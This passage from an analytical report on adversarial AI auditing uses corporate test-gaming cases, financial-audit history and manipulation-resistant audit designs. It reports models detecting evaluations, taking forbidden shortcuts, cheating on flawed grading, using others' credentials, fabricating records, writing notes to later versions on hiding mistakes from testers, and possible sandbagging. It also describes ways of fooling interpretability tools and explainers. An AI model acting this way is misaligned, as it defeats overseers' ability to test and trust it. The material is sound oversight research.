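The case also weakens two of the critics' replies, that penalties deter cheating and that insiders would expose it. Volkswagen faced heavy penalties, and in 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements. The scheme still ran for about six years before the EPA issued its first notice in September 2015. If thirty insiders had each had an independent 2% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret for six years would have been under 3%. Either far fewer people knew, or insiders are less likely to talk than that. A week after the notice, the EPA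 announced that it would screen for such devices in future checks.

In a less clear-cut case, Meta repeated Japanese regulators' searches of its advert library and deleted the scam adverts it found. Internal documents described the aim as making problem adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff reported that their searches turned up no scam adverts on the last four days of the effort. Meta then added the tactic to a playbook for other countries and compiled lists of keywords that regulators there might use.

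The regulators were using a few searches as a sample of the whole platform, and Meta removed adverts from that sample far more thoroughly than from the rest. Its spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair answer for the adverts it deleted, but the sample still no longer represented the platform. An AI developer could likewise fix a model's behaviour only on the questions it expects from an auditor, and describe each fix as a real improvement.

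The remaining case involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena on which people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned to appeal to human voters, but released a different version to the public. The released version later ranked below several older rivals, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

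Whether this was deceit is debatable. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that LMArena didn't forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Meta did not mention that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it changed its policies. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different versions of the model used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

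The leaderboard's rules also made selection easy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many variants privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. The paper counted 27 private Meta variants before Llama 4's release. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their arithmetic is sound. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer could mislead an auditor in the same way by training many models and presenting the most convenient one.

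The stakes were much lower than Volkswagen's. LMArena could not fine anyone, and a good ranking brought little beyond publicity. The case suggests that companies will stretch the rules of a test even for modest gains when they face almost no penalty.

### No known case with an interpretability tool

None of these three cases involved an interpretability tool. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of a company altering a model to mislead such a tool. In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues listed only other kinds of incidents. For example, Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study in 2020, and platforms delayed or withheld data that they had promised or that the law required.

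Critics can fairly object that the adversarial argument rests on laboratory demonstrations and analogies with other industries rather than known cases of manipulation. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence, because manipulation could go unnoticed. If 20 developers had manipulated an interpretability audit and each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, there would be a 36% chance that no case had come to light. With 60 such developers, the chance would fall below 5%. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against widespread manipulation, but it is little evidence that no more than a handful of companies, or none at all, have done it.

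Developers have also had little reason to try to deceive auditors, since the gain from cheating (g in the inspection game) stays small while few decisions depend on an interpretability audit. Volkswagen had a strong reason to cheat, because it could not sell a car that failed the emissions test.

### What a false clean report costs

A false clean report can be worse than no report if it leads people to drop other precautions. For example, a hospital might stop having a pharmacist check the doses that an AI assistant suggests. After Meta's effort in Japan to head off verification rules, a prominent legislator said that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and the country did not impose the rules. Japan's communications ministry declined to comment and may have had other reasons for not imposing them.

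This premise is easiest to dispute for low-stakes products, where guarding against a false report may not be worthwhile. But OpenAI now sells models that it rates at the Critical level for cyberattack capabilities, according to its safety documentation as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and it relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. A false report that such safeguards work could endanger people who never use the product and had no say in whether to trust the audit.

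The four premises therefore support adversarial audits only where a clean report is valuable to the developer, a false one would do a lot of harm, and other people are unlikely to discover the deception.

### When the model itself reacts to the test

Some people argue that audit tools need to resist manipulation even if the developer is honest, because a model may behave differently when someone examines it.

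Extensive evidence now shows that models recognize tests. OpenAI reports that its models get better at this with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models notice artificial data, obstacles that look like traps and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

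Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better, though. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real use. In a test of whether the models respected warnings they came across while working, all six did worse than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

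The likely explanation is that the models often misjudged the test's purpose. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The sample was small and the tests matched real cases only approximately, but the study shows that an auditor can also mistake a safe model for a dangerous one.

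A newer model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the reaction people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated in a separate programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, which suggests that its good results in obvious traps may not carry over.

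A developer can be open about its model's attempts to hide things. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had repeatedly written instructions for later versions of itself on hiding mistakes from testers. An auditor in that position is working with a company that wants to expose what its model conceals.

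Up to a point, the auditor needs the same protections here as against a dishonest company, because in both cases she needs evidence from inside the model or from real use. But the two problems need different remedies.

| Precaution | Against a dishonest developer | Against a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping test questions secret | Strong, because the developer can't train the model on them | Weak, because a model may recognize an artificial scenario it has never seen |
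| Building tests from records of real use | Weak, unless the auditor can verify the records | Strong, if the simulated details are consistent |
| Checking that customers get the audited model | Strong | No help, because it is the same model |
| Choosing a tool the developer didn't expect | Strong | Some help, if training has made the usual tools less reliable |
| Penalties for misleading the auditor | Strong, if detection is likely enough | No direct effect |

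The biggest difference between a dishonest developer and a deceptive model is that the developer can tailor the model to a known tool. It can run feature visualization itself, see what the auditor would see, and retrain the network until the picture looks harmless. A model can change its answers, and perhaps some of its activations, but it can't normally adjust its own weights against a particular tool and check the result, so it has no obvious way to build a circuit that fools the tool.

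An honest developer could produce a similar effect by accident. If a company penalizes a model during training whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. The auditor should therefore ask whether the company used her tools in training, and an honest company will tell her.

Protection against a deceptive model depends heavily on the developer's help. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between tests and real use only because OpenAI holds the records of real use. OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search adversarially for its models' failures, and according to Infobae these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These audits treat the model as an adversary, but OpenAI runs them and supplies everything they need. Someone who worries only about deceptive models should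 therefore want closer cooperation with developers, and that worry does little to justify auditing the developer as an adversary.

The two problems can also occur together. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, either by its own choice or because people instructed it to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The poor score would look the same in both cases, so an auditor would need the instructions and training records to tell which had happened. She would have to get them from the company that might have given the order.

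## What financial auditing assumes about management

Financial auditors have faced the same problem for more than a century. They check a company's accounts largely against records that its managers produced, and a dishonest manager will have falsified the records too. English judges at first let auditors assume that managers were honest. Standard-setters have since withdrawn that permission, but they haven't told auditors to assume dishonesty.

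### The watchdog of 1896

Every year from 1890 to 1893, the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill Company in England exaggerated the quantity and value of the company's cotton and yarn. The company reported profits and paid dividends while it was losing money, and it collapsed in 1894. *The Duties of Auditors*, an 1896 editorial in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald, reprints long passages of the judgment that followed. The auditors had copied the value of this stock from a summary signed by the manager and had marked the balance sheet entry "as per manager's certificate".

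The auditors could have caught the manager by checking his stock summary against the company's own records of cotton bought and yarn sold. Suppose a mill starts the year with 100,000 pounds of cotton, buys 500,000 and sells 400,000 pounds of yarn. Spinning wasted 20 to 25% of the cotton, so making that much yarn would use between 500,000 and 533,000 pounds and leave between 67,000 and 100,000. If the manager's summary shows 250,000, something is wrong. The appeal judges accepted that a comparison like this would have exposed the fraud.

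The trial judge had ordered the auditors to repay the dividends because he thought the accounts should have made them suspicious. Three appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision, reasoning that taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty and that everyone who knew the manager trusted him. Lord Justice Lopes wrote the passage that auditors still quote, which Going Concern's *#TBT* reprints. He wrote that an auditor "is a watchdog not a bloodhound", and that an auditor who takes reasonable care may assume the company's trusted employees are honest. Lindley, another of the judges, objected to the idea that an auditor is "bound to be suspicious, as distinguished from reasonably careful".

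The judges did expect an auditor to look harder once something ought to have aroused suspicion. But a competent fraudster avoids arousing it, so this rule left auditors least protected against the people most likely to deceive them. The Supreme Court of Canada later applied Lopes's test to a case where a cashier had stolen from his employer for nearly six years. The auditors could have found the thefts by comparing the bank's deposit slips with the cash book, but the court held that they had no duty to do so while nobody suspected the cashier.

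Before the 1890s, auditors disagreed about their responsibilities, partly because courts had decided few cases. Chandler (1996), in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, writes that the Kingston judgment and another from 1895 appeared to settle the question. According to the Hawke's Bay Herald, a leading London paper complained that the judges had reduced auditors to counting machines. The Herald itself thought the judgment fair, but proposed that the law should prescribe which books a company keeps and punish any officer who certifies a false valuation. Modern auditing relies on versions of both ideas.

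The rule about stock did not last. In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the American drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. The company had listed stock in imaginary warehouses and debts owed by imaginary customers. The American auditing profession responded by requiring auditors to attend stock counts and write to customers about what they owed, even when they had no reason to distrust management.

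### Neither honest nor dishonest

The present American rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Its fraud standard descends from one that the accounting profession wrote in the same year, which the PCAOB's *AU Section 316* preserves. The current version, *AS 2401*, requires the auditor to keep in mind that fraud may have occurred, whatever her past experience with the company or her beliefs about its managers. She should "avoid assumptions that management is honest or dishonest". Auditors call this attitude professional scepticism.

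The neutral wording applies only to the auditor's beliefs. Her procedures follow the design rule in several places, because the standards require some precautions against fraud even when she sees no sign of it.

The first is against management override, in which senior people bypass controls that work well on everybody else. A company may require two signatures on every payment, but that does little good if the finance director can order both people to sign. The international standard, the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), treats override as a risk at every company, regardless of the auditor's own assessment. (The IAASB, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, writes standards for auditors worldwide.) The auditor always has to examine three things:

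- entries in the accounts, especially those made at the end of the reporting period;
- accounting estimates, for signs that managers lean in a convenient direction;
- large transactions outside the normal course of business, for whether they have a genuine commercial purpose.

According to PCAOB guidance, false journal entries often involve accounts that the company seldom uses, come from people who don't normally make entries, appear after the books have closed with little explanation, or consist of round numbers. For estimates, the auditor compares last year's figures with what happened. Underestimating bad debts once may be bad luck, but a company that does it every year is probably biased.

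The second standing precaution is that, under both sets of rules, the auditor presumes a company may have falsified its revenue. She can conclude that the presumption doesn't apply to a particular company, but she has to write down why. The presumption makes sense because investors watch revenue more closely than any other figure, which gives managers the most reason to inflate it. It works like the test of whether a company would lose something if the auditor found the truth, applied in advance to one kind of claim.

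The IAASB's standard also requires auditors responding to fraud risks to be unpredictable in which procedures they perform, when, and how extensively. The PCAOB's examples include counting cash without warning and visiting a warehouse on an unexpected date. It also suggests that an auditor observing a stock count might open boxes, test the purity of perfumes or chemicals, and check for goods stacked in hollow squares, which look solid from outside but are empty in the middle.

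The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely check whether documents are authentic and are not trained as experts in forgery. If several employees give an auditor the same false explanation, or an outside party colludes with management, she may do everything correctly and still accept false evidence. The PCAOB adds that procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud. A financial audit therefore gives "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, it offers more protection against deception than AAL-2, where auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, and much less than AAL-4.

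### What the revised ISA 240 changed

The IAASB's 16 members unanimously approved its revised standard in March 2025, and the board published it that July. It applies to audits of accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts, which usually finishes early in 2028, so nobody can yet know whether it helps auditors find more fraud.

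The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains why the board removed a reference to auditors' beliefs, based on past experience, about the honesty of managers. The old standard included the reference to remind auditors to set those beliefs aside, and some respondents wanted to keep it for that reason. The board thought that even a reminder might draw attention to the past, and it wanted auditors to look at each year's audit with "a fresh pair of eyes".

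The board also removed a sentence that allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms objected that clients and courts might now expect them to authenticate everything. Regulators thought the change didn't go far enough, because a more general standard still contains the same permission. The board left that question to another project. In practice, the duty changed less than the wording. Auditors must investigate signs of forgery, such as duplicated serial numbers, unfamiliar fonts or a file edited after it was supposedly final, but they still don't have to look for them.

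Some respondents wanted the board to go further and require a "suspicious mindset". The board refused because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones, in which investigators already have grounds to look for fraud. The board agreed with Lindley's 1896 protest on this narrow point, but reached the opposite conclusion about trusting managers.

Under other new requirements, auditors must not design their procedures to favour evidence that supports management. They must find out how the company's whistleblowing scheme works, if it has one, and how managers deal with the allegations it produces. In reports on listed companies, they must label any key matter that relates to fraud.

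The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, takes effect on the same date. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit* describes a project to consider whether AS 2401 needs revising.

### What makes neutrality workable

An auditor can remain neutral about whether managers are honest because much of the evidence that would expose dishonest ones is outside their control. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in at least two accounts, helps her find that evidence.

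Suppose a manager invents a $100,000 sale to a customer who doesn't exist. He has to record both the revenue and a $100,000 debt owed by the customer. The debt goes unpaid, and after some months it looks suspicious. He can record a payment to clear it, but then the books show $100,000 in the bank that the bank doesn't have. He can keep moving the false amount to other accounts, perhaps by inventing stock or equipment, but he can't remove it without admitting a loss. Sooner or later it is likely to reach an account that someone outside the company also keeps a record of.

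The auditor then writes to banks about balances, and to customers about what they owe and whether a contract has side agreements. This is called confirmation, and it works only if they reply directly to her.

Managers must also vouch for the accounts in writing. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify its financial reports, and an executive who knowingly and wilfully certifies a false one can face up to 20 years in prison. Under the IAASB's rules, managers must also state in writing that they have told the auditor about any fraud they know of or suspect. A dishonest manager will sign this too, but the signature makes it much harder for him to claim later that he forgot to mention something or was never asked.

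Deceiving an auditor is an offence in itself. American law forbids officers and directors from misleading an auditor. In Britain, someone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor a misleading statement can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors can therefore punish the lie without proving the whole of the complicated fraud it concealed.

If a company refuses access, the auditor can respond in public. She can qualify her opinion, which means approving the accounts except for something she couldn't check. She can also decline to give an opinion or, in serious cases, resign. The IAASB lists denying auditors access to records, staff or customers as a possible sign that managers are concealing fraud. An American auditor may also have to report an illegal act to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A listed company can't do without an audit, so refusing access has consequences.

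The PCAOB oversees financial auditors. It decides which firms may audit American listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body whose standards would need the government's approval and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### How much fraud auditors find

External auditors uncover only a small share of the frauds that come to light. In its 2024 survey of 1,921 cases worldwide, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external audits detected 3% of them, while tips detected 43%. Most of those cases were thefts by employees, often too small to matter to the accounts as a whole, and audits aren't designed to catch them. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a more relevant group, 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996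 and 2004. Auditors uncovered about 10% of them, fewer than employees or the media did.

These counts understate what audits achieve. They leave out false figures that auditors made companies correct before publication, and frauds that managers abandoned because they expected an auditor to find them. But they also leave out frauds that nobody found.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how common corporate fraud is. They used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced all its clients to hire new auditors while under close scrutiny. If that scrutiny exposed nearly every fraud at those companies, the lower rate of exposed fraud at other companies shows how much normally goes undetected. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and that roughly one in ten large listed American companies commits securities fraud in any given year. They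 assumed that Andersen's former clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which they tested but couldn't prove. Their estimate also covers a broad range of misconduct, much of it less brazen than inventing customers.

Those figures matter for the argument that deception by AI developers must be rare because nobody has caught a developer doing it. Listed companies face yearly audits, and their executives can go to prison for false certification, yet an appreciable share of these companies still seem to commit fraud. An AI developer with a comparable motive faces fewer checks. However, the incentive to inflate a share price is far stronger than any current incentive to mislead an interpretability auditor.

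An audit can fail even when outside evidence exists, as happened at Wirecard, a German payments company. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to sign the accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion that was supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines. The two banks named in the documents said the documents were false. Wirecard conceded that the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days. EY had approved the accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several of those years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money to confirm it directly, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

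EY could have used a reliable procedure but seems to have accepted a weaker version, in which the confirmation came from people who might have been part of the fraud. When it insisted on confirmation directly from the banks, the deception was exposed within days. AS 2401 warns that a colluding third party may provide a false confirmation, so better rules alone would not have helped much.

The precautions are also expensive. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and auditors of larger companies must also test those controls. In 2009, SEC staff found that companies subject to both requirements had spent an average of about $2.9 million a year on them before a 2007 reform and about $2.3 million afterwards. Congress later exempted smaller companies from the auditor's test.

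A rough calculation suggests why. Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the cost of corporate fraud at about 1.6% of companies' share value each year. For a company worth $1 billion, that averages $16 million a year, so spending $2.3 million is worthwhile if it prevents about a seventh of the damage. For a company worth $100 million, the average is $1.6 million, so the same spending couldn't pay for itself even if it prevented all fraud. Smaller companies spent less than $2.3 million, but their costs didn't fall in proportion to their size. An AI regulator that required the same precautions from every developer would run into the same problem.

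### The Gujarat trial

Financial auditors may be neutral about managers, but the managers' companies still pay them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when this arrangement changes. They worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where about half of the industrial plants they studied later turned out to exceed at least some pollution limits.

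Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator. Auditors could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and those who filed false reports could lose certification. In practice, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking the measurements properly would usually have cost around 40,000, and some auditors evidently weren't measuring anything.

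The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers chose about half at random and changed their audits in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
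4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at some plants that had kept the old system. For dust from boiler chimneys, ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Invented figures tend to cluster just below the limit because they show compliance without attracting attention.

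The table gives the results for all pollutants together, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. The regulator already had a record of acting on evidence, and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these plants in the year before the trial.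 Accurate reports might have changed less in a place where nobody enforced the rules.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked her readings, and checks alone would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

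Few regulators have followed the example. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. When Congress debated Sarbanes-Oxley, three former heads of the SEC supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left it out.

For AI audits, the Gujarat trial supports Brundage and colleagues' proposal to separate auditors' pay from the company they examine. It provides less evidence on whether to assume that developers deceive auditors. The auditors in Gujarat knew or could easily have known the truth and reported something else. A developer that alters a model to fool an interpretability tool deceives an auditor who is trying to be accurate, and changing how she is paid won't help her detect the deception.

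Repeat checks are also less reliable for interpretability audits than for pollution audits. An engineer who measures the same chimney a week later gets an independent reading, but a second auditor who runs feature visualization on the same doctored network gets the same false picture as the first. Repeat checks would catch a lazy or lenient interpretability auditor, but they would catch a deceptive developer only if the second team used a different method.

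### How far the analogy reaches

Several financial auditing habits would transfer easily because they require no belief about anyone's honesty. The presumption about revenue could become a presumption about whichever safety claim a release depends on. Testing late entries could become a search for late changes to a model, such as a short training run ordered by someone outside the usual team a week before the audit. An auditor could also compare a developer's earlier safety predictions with what happened after release, as financial auditors compare last year's estimate of bad debts with the debts that customers failed to pay. If a company has underestimated the rate of jailbreaks for three models in a row, the auditor should give less weight to its estimate for the fourth.

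Transluce and Apollo Research can already say publicly when a refusal by OpenAI has limited their conclusions, which is partly equivalent to a financial auditor's qualified opinion. But a listed company needs an audit opinion and suffers if it gets a bad one, whereas OpenAI can release a model whatever its assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors under carefully controlled terms, so confidentiality is a weaker objection than companies sometimes suggest.

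The largest gap is the lack of outside confirmations. A financial auditor who doubts a bank balance can ask the bank. If an interpretability auditor doubts that a feature in a model detects assault rifles, no third party keeps a record of what the feature does. Customers know what answers the model gave them, and a cloud provider may know how much computing power the developer used. Either might contradict the developer's account of which model it deployed or how long it trained the model, but neither can confirm a reading of the model's internals.

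A neural network also has nothing like double-entry bookkeeping, which forces a manager who records a false sale to make further false entries that he can't control indefinitely. A developer can use training to search for a change to the network that leaves almost everything else as it was, as the attack on the weapon detector did. That attack left a trace, the mismatch between the penguin picture and the rifle photographs, but no rule of arithmetic guarantees that a trace will exist or shows the auditor where to look.

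Financial auditors also have rules that define a correct answer, such as when a company may count a sale as revenue, so they can call a figure wrong and expect other accountants to agree. Estimates leave some room for argument, which managers exploit, but that room is limited. Interpretability has no comparable rules, so a developer that picks the most flattering method, as the bank described by Bordt and colleagues could, breaks no standard. Until the field agrees on which method suits which claim, auditors will struggle to distinguish a manipulated explanation from a merely convenient one, and a law against misleading them would be hard to enforce.

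An interpretability auditor has an advantage over a financial auditor, who can't replay last year's trading and so has to rely on samples and records. With a full copy of a model, the interpretability auditor can run it as often as she likes on inputs the developer has never seen, and every run is direct evidence of what that copy does. The developer could then deceive her only about the copy itself, how it compares with the deployed model, or the meaning of what she sees inside it.

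An interpretability auditor also lacks a financial auditor's experience of fraud. The PCAOB's descriptions of false entries and hollow stacks of goods draw on decades of cases in which managers deceived auditors. For interpretability tools, the only cases come from researchers. An auditor could still start a list of warning signs from the traces their attacks left, such as whole layers of units that produce the same picture. But researchers publish their methods and mostly try to show that an attack is possible, while a company that wanted to hide something would have no reason to use a method already on the list.

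## Audit designs that resist manipulation, and what they cost

A list of warning signs helps an auditor only against published tricks. She can also take away a developer's opportunities to cheat, so she doesn't have to recognise each trick. Researchers have proposed several designs for this. Most protect the conditions in which the auditor uses her tools, and few make the tools themselves harder to fool.

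| Design | What it defeats | What the auditor still trusts | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor runs her own tools on the weights | Falsified activations; a company that watches her tests | That the copy matches the product and nobody trained it to mislead her tools | Internals |
| Secret tools and random settings | Models tailored to one tool or setting | That the company can't beat a whole family of tools | Internals or outputs, depending on the tool |
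| Matching the audited model to the deployed one | Swapped models | The model itself | Mostly outputs |
| Hidden test questions | Answers falsified only for the test | That the questions represent real use | Outputs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A wrong model or a wrong calculation | The model's training | Either, but so far mainly outputs |
| Trusted hardware | Spying or tampering during the audit | The chip's manufacturer and the model's training | Either |
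| Training records | Doctored models | That the records are complete | How the company made the model |

### Running her own tools on the weights

When the developer hosts an audit, the auditor receives activations through the developer's software, and the developer can record her questions. She avoids both problems if she has a copy of the weights and runs her tools on her own machines. She can also run experiments the developer didn't prepare for, such as training the copy a little further or disabling some units to see whether a suspicious picture changes.

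Holding the weights protects the auditor from a company that interferes during the audit, but much less from one that altered the model beforehand. If she ran feature visualization on her own copy of the altered weapon detector, she would still see a penguin.

How much an auditor gains from deeper access depends on what she is looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares this gain with the gain from asking more questions or using a larger probe. Its simulated auditor first received only the model's answer, then the raw score behind it, then the activations of each hidden layer, starting with the layer nearest the output.

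Deeper access reduced the average error in estimating a fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was fairly large. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. The probe had to tell these replies from honest ones, and its score could range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). With only the model's decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing.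 Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69.

That score is modest. If the probe's ratings follow bell curves, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest reply would catch only about 17% of the false ones. Evidence accumulates over many replies, since she would expect about five flags among 100 honest replies and about 17 among 100 false ones. But a company that falsified only two or three of 100 replies would look much like an honest one.

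The target models in both tasks were small classifiers with five inputs. In the second task, the developer also passed on genuine activations from another input. The developer didn't forge activations or retrain the model, so the experiment covers only a fairly crude form of cheating.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for each other, which gives companies and auditors room to bargain. For example, a company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries. Extra queries can replace internal access for measuring the fairness gap if the answers are honest, but they didn't help at all when the auditor saw only decisions and some of those were false. An auditor who accepts extra queries in place of internal access is therefore assuming that the company answers them truthfully.

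The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Activations from a single hidden layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of hidden-layer access without handing over the whole model.

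However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model chooses a different answer because the user seems to have harmful intentions, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often lowered these scores, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the original lies. A hospital assistant could invent doses for reasons unlike an instruction to lie, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a score of 0.99 would carry over.

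### Secret tools and random settings

Keeping the auditor's choice of tool secret makes it harder for a developer to tailor a model to that tool, but it gives limited protection when several tools share a weakness. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) considers a company that knows neither the auditor's tool nor the date of the audit. The company can still use the disguise that Slack and colleagues developed against LIME and SHAP, because both tools send the model altered records that don't look like real people.

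Carmichael and Scheirer's defence looks for models that treat such records differently. The auditor collects real records of her own and notes the model's decisions on them. For each altered record, she finds the most similar real ones and compares their decisions with the model's decision on the altered record. Let s be the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and o the distance to neighbours with the opposite one. The record's score is:

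o / (o + s)

Suppose the model approves an altered loan application. The similar applicants it approved are at a distance of 4, and those it refused are at a distance of 1. The score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, low enough to look odd. If altered records score much lower than real ones overall, the company may be hiding how the model works. The auditor can also replace the oddest altered records with new ones and then run LIME or SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this exposed the features the company had tried to conceal.

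The defence needs only query access, so it doesn't examine a model's internals. It also requires the auditor to have enough realistic records. It wouldn't detect other kinds of bias in a model that answered altered and real records consistently.

Random settings matter most when the company runs the tool itself. LIME draws its altered records at random, so a bank could repeat the draw until it got a flattering explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by having both sides choose the random numbers. The bank commits to a secret number, the customer then sends another, and their sum determines the draw. With single digits, if the bank committed to 7 and the customer sent 5, the sum would be 12 and both would use the last digit, 2. The bank can't steer the result because it chose first, and the customer can't because she doesn't know the bank's number.

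Secret settings are a weaker defence for feature visualization. A fooling circuit detects visualizations regardless of their starting noise, so changing the noise wouldn't help. Gradient Slingshots might be easier to disrupt, because it prepares the network for a particular range of starting points, and an auditor could start outside it.

If the auditor keeps a tool secret, other experts can't check it and the company can't contest it. Keeping only the random numbers secret reduces both problems, because the auditor can publish the method in advance and the numbers afterwards. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the audit.

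### Matching the audited model to the product

An auditor can compare the model she examined with the one that customers use by sending both the same prompts. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting patterns "statistical model signatures" and include them in AAL-2 audits. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question in 700 of 1,000 attempts and the customers' model does so in 600, chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

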